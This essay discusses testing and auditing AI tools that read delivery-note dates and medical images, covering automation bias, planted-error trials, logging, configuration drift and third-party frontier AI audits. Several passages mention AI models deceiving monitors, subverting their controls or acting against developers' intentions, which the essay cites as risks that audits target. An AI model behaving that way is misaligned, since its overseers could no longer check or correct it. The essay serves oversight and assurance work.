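In the first weeks of a trial, staff can work as usual without seeing the tool's dates, while the firm compares their dates with the tool's. This exposes practical problems, such as failed uploads, without putting the audit at risk. It doesn't show whether staff will catch the tool's errors once they see its answers, which the legal duty of human oversight depends on.

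Experiments suggest that medical readers often fail to catch an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of breast scans, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. About half the estimates were deliberately wrong.

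| Readers | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Written cases, junior trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Written cases, senior trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The last two rows show how often trainees recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy. For cancers, the junior trainees' rate fell from 92% to 48%. Experience helped in both experiments, but the senior trainees' result rests on ten people and invented cases, so I wouldn't count on it elsewhere. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues did adjust their main analysis to account for the 300 answers coming from only 20 people, which is the same problem as having ten pages from one client.

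*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports milder results. Readers of X-rays saw a heatmap and the AI's yes-or-no decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. For students, the changes were +13.0 and −9.6. At those rates, students would gain on average from any AI that was right more than 42% of the time. But a gain in average accuracy is much less useful in cut-off testing, where the aim is to find the few misdated sales.

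Explanations can help and mislead at the same time. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly gave 101 American radiologists one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, or none, on 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Some of this gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without.

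AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a Korean study of 10 readers and 100 chest cases. Better-written explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but raised their odds of accepting wrong ones by 71%. In one case, four of five readers accepted a wrong cancer diagnosis that came with a persuasive explanation. Expertise reduced the odds of accepting wrong suggestions by 46%.

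There is less evidence on showing readers the model's confidence. In the Korean study, readers handled the AI's advice better when the model's confidence was high (odds ratio 3.82), but those may simply have been the easier cases. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) recommends including confidence measurements in pathologists' decisions, but says their effect on training still needs a long-term study. The junior trainees' results are a reason for caution, because they were also shown a percentage that turned out to be wrong.

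A firm can test what helps its own reviewers catch errors by planting some. It shows them some notes with a wrong date and randomly varies whether they also see a box around the stamp, a confidence figure or the tool's reasoning. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful design. Nine radiologists read each of 20 scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart, and half the scans had a false AI finding.

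If staff catch all of 29 independent planted errors, the firm can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90%. Those 29 should be spread over many reviewers, and someone has to remove the false dates before they reach an audit file. The firm should also count the correct dates that reviewers change to wrong ones:

errors left = wrong dates × share missed + correct dates × share spoiled

Suppose the tool gets 200 of 10,000 dates wrong, and reviewers correct 60% of those but introduce errors into 0.5% of the 9,800 correct dates. That leaves 80 original errors and 49 new ones, for a total of 129. Reviewers may do worse in actual use than in a trial, because they have little reason to keep looking closely after hundreds of correct dates in a row.

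### Retesting after a change

A new model version, prompt, scanner or carrier's form can invalidate a test result. The firm should run the old and new versions on the same locked notes and compare the results note by note. Two versions can each make three errors in 773 notes but make them on different notes, which matters if the new errors all come from one client. The firm should also test some new notes, since last year's sample contains none of this year's forms.

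Repeated testing makes it more likely that a tool will pass by chance. A tool with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires no errors in 300 cases. If a firm tests ten versions with that error rate, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The test record should therefore list the failed attempts along with the pass.

### Matching failures to tests

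| Failure | Test that reveals it | Figure to report | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads dates | Private notes with established dates | Errors and 95% upper limit for each group, adjusted for clients | Accuracy on forms not in the sample |
| Passes January deliveries as December | A separate set of January deliveries with a December ledger entry | Share missed, with upper limit | How many misdated sales the clients have |
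| Gets the month right by a wrong rule | Notes on which the right and wrong rules give different months | Date and month accuracy, separately | That the tool handles every contract |
| Answers without the scan | Image-removal test | Share answered with a missing, blank or wrong image | That the tool reads the right scan correctly |
| Follows the file instead of the stamp | Altered stamp, with everything else unchanged | Share of answers that follow the stamp | That it can read faded stamps |
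| Gives false reasons | Comparison of each cited fact with the page | Share of cited facts that are true | That those facts led to the answer |
| States too much confidence | Comparison of confidence with outcomes | ECE, Brier score, AUROC and error rate among accepted answers | That any one answer is right |
| Changes its answer between runs | Three runs on the same notes | Share of notes with a changed date | That a stable date is correct |
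| Staff accept wrong dates | Planted errors in a staff trial | Share caught, share of correct dates spoiled and number of reviewers | Vigilance after months with few errors |
| Gets worse after an update | Old and new versions on locked notes, plus fresh notes | Notes that became right and notes that became wrong | That the next update will be safe |

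## Records, access and independent audit

A test shows how often a tool misreads dates, but a regulator may ask three years later about one particular sale. The firm then needs a record that shows an outsider what the model received for that sale, what it returned and what a person did with the answer.

### The record for one delivery note

Suppose the model misread the 3 January stamp on Harlow Ltd's delivery note as 8 January but still put the sale in the right month, and a reviewer corrected the date. The table lists what the file should hold and what a customer of a hosted model may be unable to get.

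| Field | Entry for this note | What a hosted service may not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | Scan of 2,480 by 3,508 pixels, its hash, who sent it and when | Nothing, since the firm holds it |
| Preparation | Reduced to 924 by 1,307 pixels, no text recognition | The reduced copy, if the vendor did the shrinking |
| Crops | One enlarged view of the stamp, with coordinates | Crops the model made while reasoning |
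| Model | Exact version, time, request number | The filters and routing rules in force that day |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, randomness, output format | Numerical precision |
| Prompt | Full instructions and every other file sent, including the email about a late truck | The vendor's own standing instructions |
| Output | "8 January", "January" and the written reasoning | The full chain of thought |
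| Confidence | 95% stated, 88% after rescaling, version of the rescaling curve | Token probabilities |
| Evidence link | Box around the stamp on page 1 | Nothing, if the prompt asks for it |
| Reviewer's action | Name and time; opened the full-size scan, changed the date to 3 January, confirmed it with the carrier | Nothing |

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, so if the scan's hash matches the logged one three years later, that shows it is the scan the firm logged. This works only if the person who could swap the scan can't also rewrite the log. Saving the same picture in another format also changes the hash, so the firm has to keep the file exactly as it arrived.

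Coordinates need a note of which version of the image they refer to. For example, a stamp that starts 611 pixels from the left edge of the reduced copy starts 1,640 pixels from the left edge of the original.

The firm should keep the model's wrong date, "8 January", beside the correction. If staff overwrite wrong dates, nobody can later count the model's errors or notice that most of them come from one carrier's stamps. Recording only "approved" is also not enough, because it doesn't show whether the reviewer opened the scan.

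A firm can fill some of the gaps in the last column itself. If it shrinks each page to the vendor's size limit before sending it, the copy on file should match what the model received. The full chain of thought is harder to get. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it negotiated privileged access to a handful of OpenAI's models, including their raw chains of thought. This suggests that ordinary customers see less. When a vendor doesn't supply a field, the firm should record that, since a blank could also mean that somebody forgot to fill it in.

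### The privacy cost of keeping images

A delivery note can show a driver's signature or a customer's home address, and hospital images are far more sensitive. Each extra copy increases the risk of a leak. Data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR restrict keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, so each image needs a deletion date.

The hash helps a little, because the firm can keep one scan under restricted access and put only its hash and location in the AI log. But the firm can't delete the scan, because nobody can recover a picture from a hash. Keeping only a crop of the stamp would reveal less, but a later reviewer couldn't tell whether the stamp came from the customer's warehouse or the post room, or whether the note belonged to invoice 4417.

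### Why a second run may not match

Even with a complete record, a reviewer who repeats the model's run the next day could get a different date. Suppose the model assigns one digit of the date a probability of 0.60 of being "3" and 0.40 of being "8", and picks at random in those proportions. Two runs will agree on that digit 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

Setting the randomness to zero makes the model always take the most likely token, but small numerical differences remain. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair the program adds first. A hosted service processes many customers' requests together, and how it groups them can change that order. The difference usually has no visible effect, but if two tokens are almost equally likely,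 it can change which one the model picks, and therefore the text that follows.

In Shergadwala's study, judge models run with randomness set to zero often cited a different word count for the same verdict. A matching "January" on a rerun therefore doesn't mean the model read the same date.

Vendors also change the system around a model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this configuration drift in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The weights can stay the same while the vendor changes the standing instructions, the filters, the tools, or the rules for routing requests between models. The routing rules may differ between users or times of day. A version name in the record therefore doesn't fully identify the system that produced the answer.

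A firm could look for silent changes by running the same locked notes every week. If a change alters the date on 1% of notes, a set of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one affected note. But some dates differ between runs even when nothing has changed. If seven of the 300 normally do, three more won't stand out, so this check will catch only larger changes.

The vendor eventually retires the model, often long before the firm is allowed to discard its audit file. After that, nobody outside the vendor can repeat the run.

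### Redoing the check without the model

A reviewer can still find out whether the sale belonged in January by opening the original scan, reading the stamp, comparing it with the carrier's record and applying the contract. That takes a few minutes and doesn't require the model.

Repeating the run serves a different purpose, which is to test how the system behaves. To find out whether the email about the late truck influenced the answer, a firm would need to repeat the run with a change, for example by altering the stamp. It has to run such tests while the model is still available and file the results, because a record of a single decision can't replace them.

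When storage or privacy limits force a firm to choose what to keep, it should protect the scan before the token probabilities. Losing the probabilities makes the tool harder to study, but if the scan is gone and the carrier has deleted its own record, nobody can check the decision.

### When the document is false

A model can correctly read a forged note. Suppose a client wants to include a January sale in the previous year's accounts and uses an image editor to change the note's date stamp to 28 December. Two independent readers will agree on the date, the evidence link will point to the right place, and the confidence will be high, perhaps justifiably, since the page does show that date. The hash will show only that the file hasn't changed since it was received.

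Provenance credentials address part of this problem. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. A camera or editing program that supports the standard attaches a digitally signed statement of how it made or changed the file. A valid credential shows that the holder of a particular signing key made that statement and that the file hasn't changed since.

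A credential doesn't show that the photographed scene is genuine. If someone prints a forged note and photographs it with a supporting camera, the credential will correctly describe an unedited photograph. A missing credential also proves little, because taking a screenshot usually removes it and many scanners never attach one. Credentials would be most useful where the firm controls the capture, for example if its own staff photograph stock with approved cameras.

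Detectors estimate from an image's pixels whether software generated or altered it. Their accuracy depends on which program made the fake and what happened to the file afterwards, since printing, scanning and compression can remove the traces they rely on. A vendor's accuracy figure for clean images from known generators is therefore a poor guide to how well the detector will work on a scanned receipt faked with a program it wasn't tested on.

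Even a good detector raises many false alarms when forgeries are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 notes are forged, and the detector catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 2% of genuine notes. It will flag nine forgeries and about 200 genuine notes, so roughly 4% of its alarms are real. Checking the flagged notes with the carriers may still be worthwhile, but a flag alone does not justify accusing a client's staff of fraud. A detector of edited images also cannot detect a wrong date that a clerk stamped on a genuine sheet of paper, because the image has not been edited.

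The stronger check, which predates this technology, is for the auditor to get the delivery record directly from the carrier rather than through the client. Under AS 1105, the US standard on audit evidence, auditors don't have to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do more work if something suggests that a document isn't genuine.

### Auditing the application or the developer

An outside auditor can examine either one firm's use of the delivery-note tool or the company that built the model. An audit of the firm's use covers the test set, the failed attempts, the staff trial and a sample of decision records. The auditor should choose the sample. If the auditor picks 60 of the 10,000 notes at random, redoes each check and finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 4.9% with 95% confidence. A sample this size is too small to establish a 1% limit, but it would quickly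 show if the firm's own figures were badly wrong.

Brundage and colleagues focus on the developer. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of leading developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of those developers' practices against relevant standards. They want audits to cover the risks of misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction. Unintended behaviour includes unreliable performance, so the audits would cover errors along with nearly everything else the company does.

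One reason to audit a whole company is that an auditor can be right about one system and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. The auditor might examine a well-behaved public product while a riskier model runs internally, or test a configuration that differs from the one customers use. Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system.

They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support:

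| Level | Length | Main access | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, chains of thought, token scores, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
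| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, training data, internal safety communications | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible in 2027 if investment began soon.

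Even at AAL-1, an auditor would see chains of thought and the scores behind token probabilities, which a firm renting the same model often can't see. An AAL-2 auditor would also reproduce some of the developer's tests and use statistical signatures to check whether the audited model is the one customers receive. This would help catch configuration drift, which customers can barely detect on their own.

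Besides access, the auditor needs computing power, prompt answers to questions, and a secure place to run tests where the developer can't watch or influence them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit.

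Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments, so they have a stake in the idea, but they also ask for a body to audit the auditors. They propose that every finding should come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. This would improve any audit, including one of a delivery-note tool.

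### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers began giving assessors inside access in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was getting employee-like access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions.

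Those redactions can be extensive. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published in November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR disclosed this and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement about the missing evidence. Audit evidence has to meet a stricter standard, because another qualified person must be able to examine it.

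Critics also question METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules that bind accountants. Gyges notes that METR itself discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. However, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR therefore avoids one conflict that ordinary auditors have, since their clients pay them, but it still depends on the developer's continued permission.

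OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Transluce, the safety lab Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Under the detailed terms Transluce published, its staff have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. They receive no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It can also ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.

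Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

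OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that, and MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the pilot, because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. That seems fair, and the assessors' right to publish what they asked for and didn't get may be as useful as the access itself, because it lets outsiders judge how far to rely on the result.

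### The December deadline

Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an external auditor, form internal teams to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

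The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the planned controls concern the alignment of models in critical areas and are meant to ensure that models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. The commitments it describes don't mention misread documents or X-rays.

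### What a hospital or an audit firm would learn

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. That risk matters to everyone, including hospitals, but a radiologist could not learn from a clean result how often the model misses a fracture.

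Some findings about a developer would help its customers more directly. Hospitals upload patients' images, so they would want to know whether an auditor had tested the vendor's protection of user data. An audit firm would want confirmation that the vendor released the same model it tested and follows its own procedures before an update. If assessors found that models sometimes hide what they are doing, both customers would have reason to rely less on the models' written reasoning.

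The error rate on last year's delivery notes, the confidence threshold and the reviewers' habit of accepting wrong dates are all outside the developer's organization, so no assessor at OpenAI or Anthropic will examine them unless the firm hires one to.

The application may also be the easier of the two to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is too early to talk of verification for loss-of-control risk, because developers don't make standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers haven't settled how to measure the risk. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around such claims. The audit firm already has one, that the tool passes fewer than 1% of January deliveries as December ones, and an outsider with enough labelled notes can refute it in a week if it is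 false.

To keep that claim current, the firm needs a fixed model version, notice before any change to the system around it, and enough time before the model is retired to rerun the locked notes on its replacement. The firm can ask the vendor for these in the contract. If the vendor won't agree to give notice of changes, the firm can't tell whether its test result still applies, and it should retest more often or choose another model.
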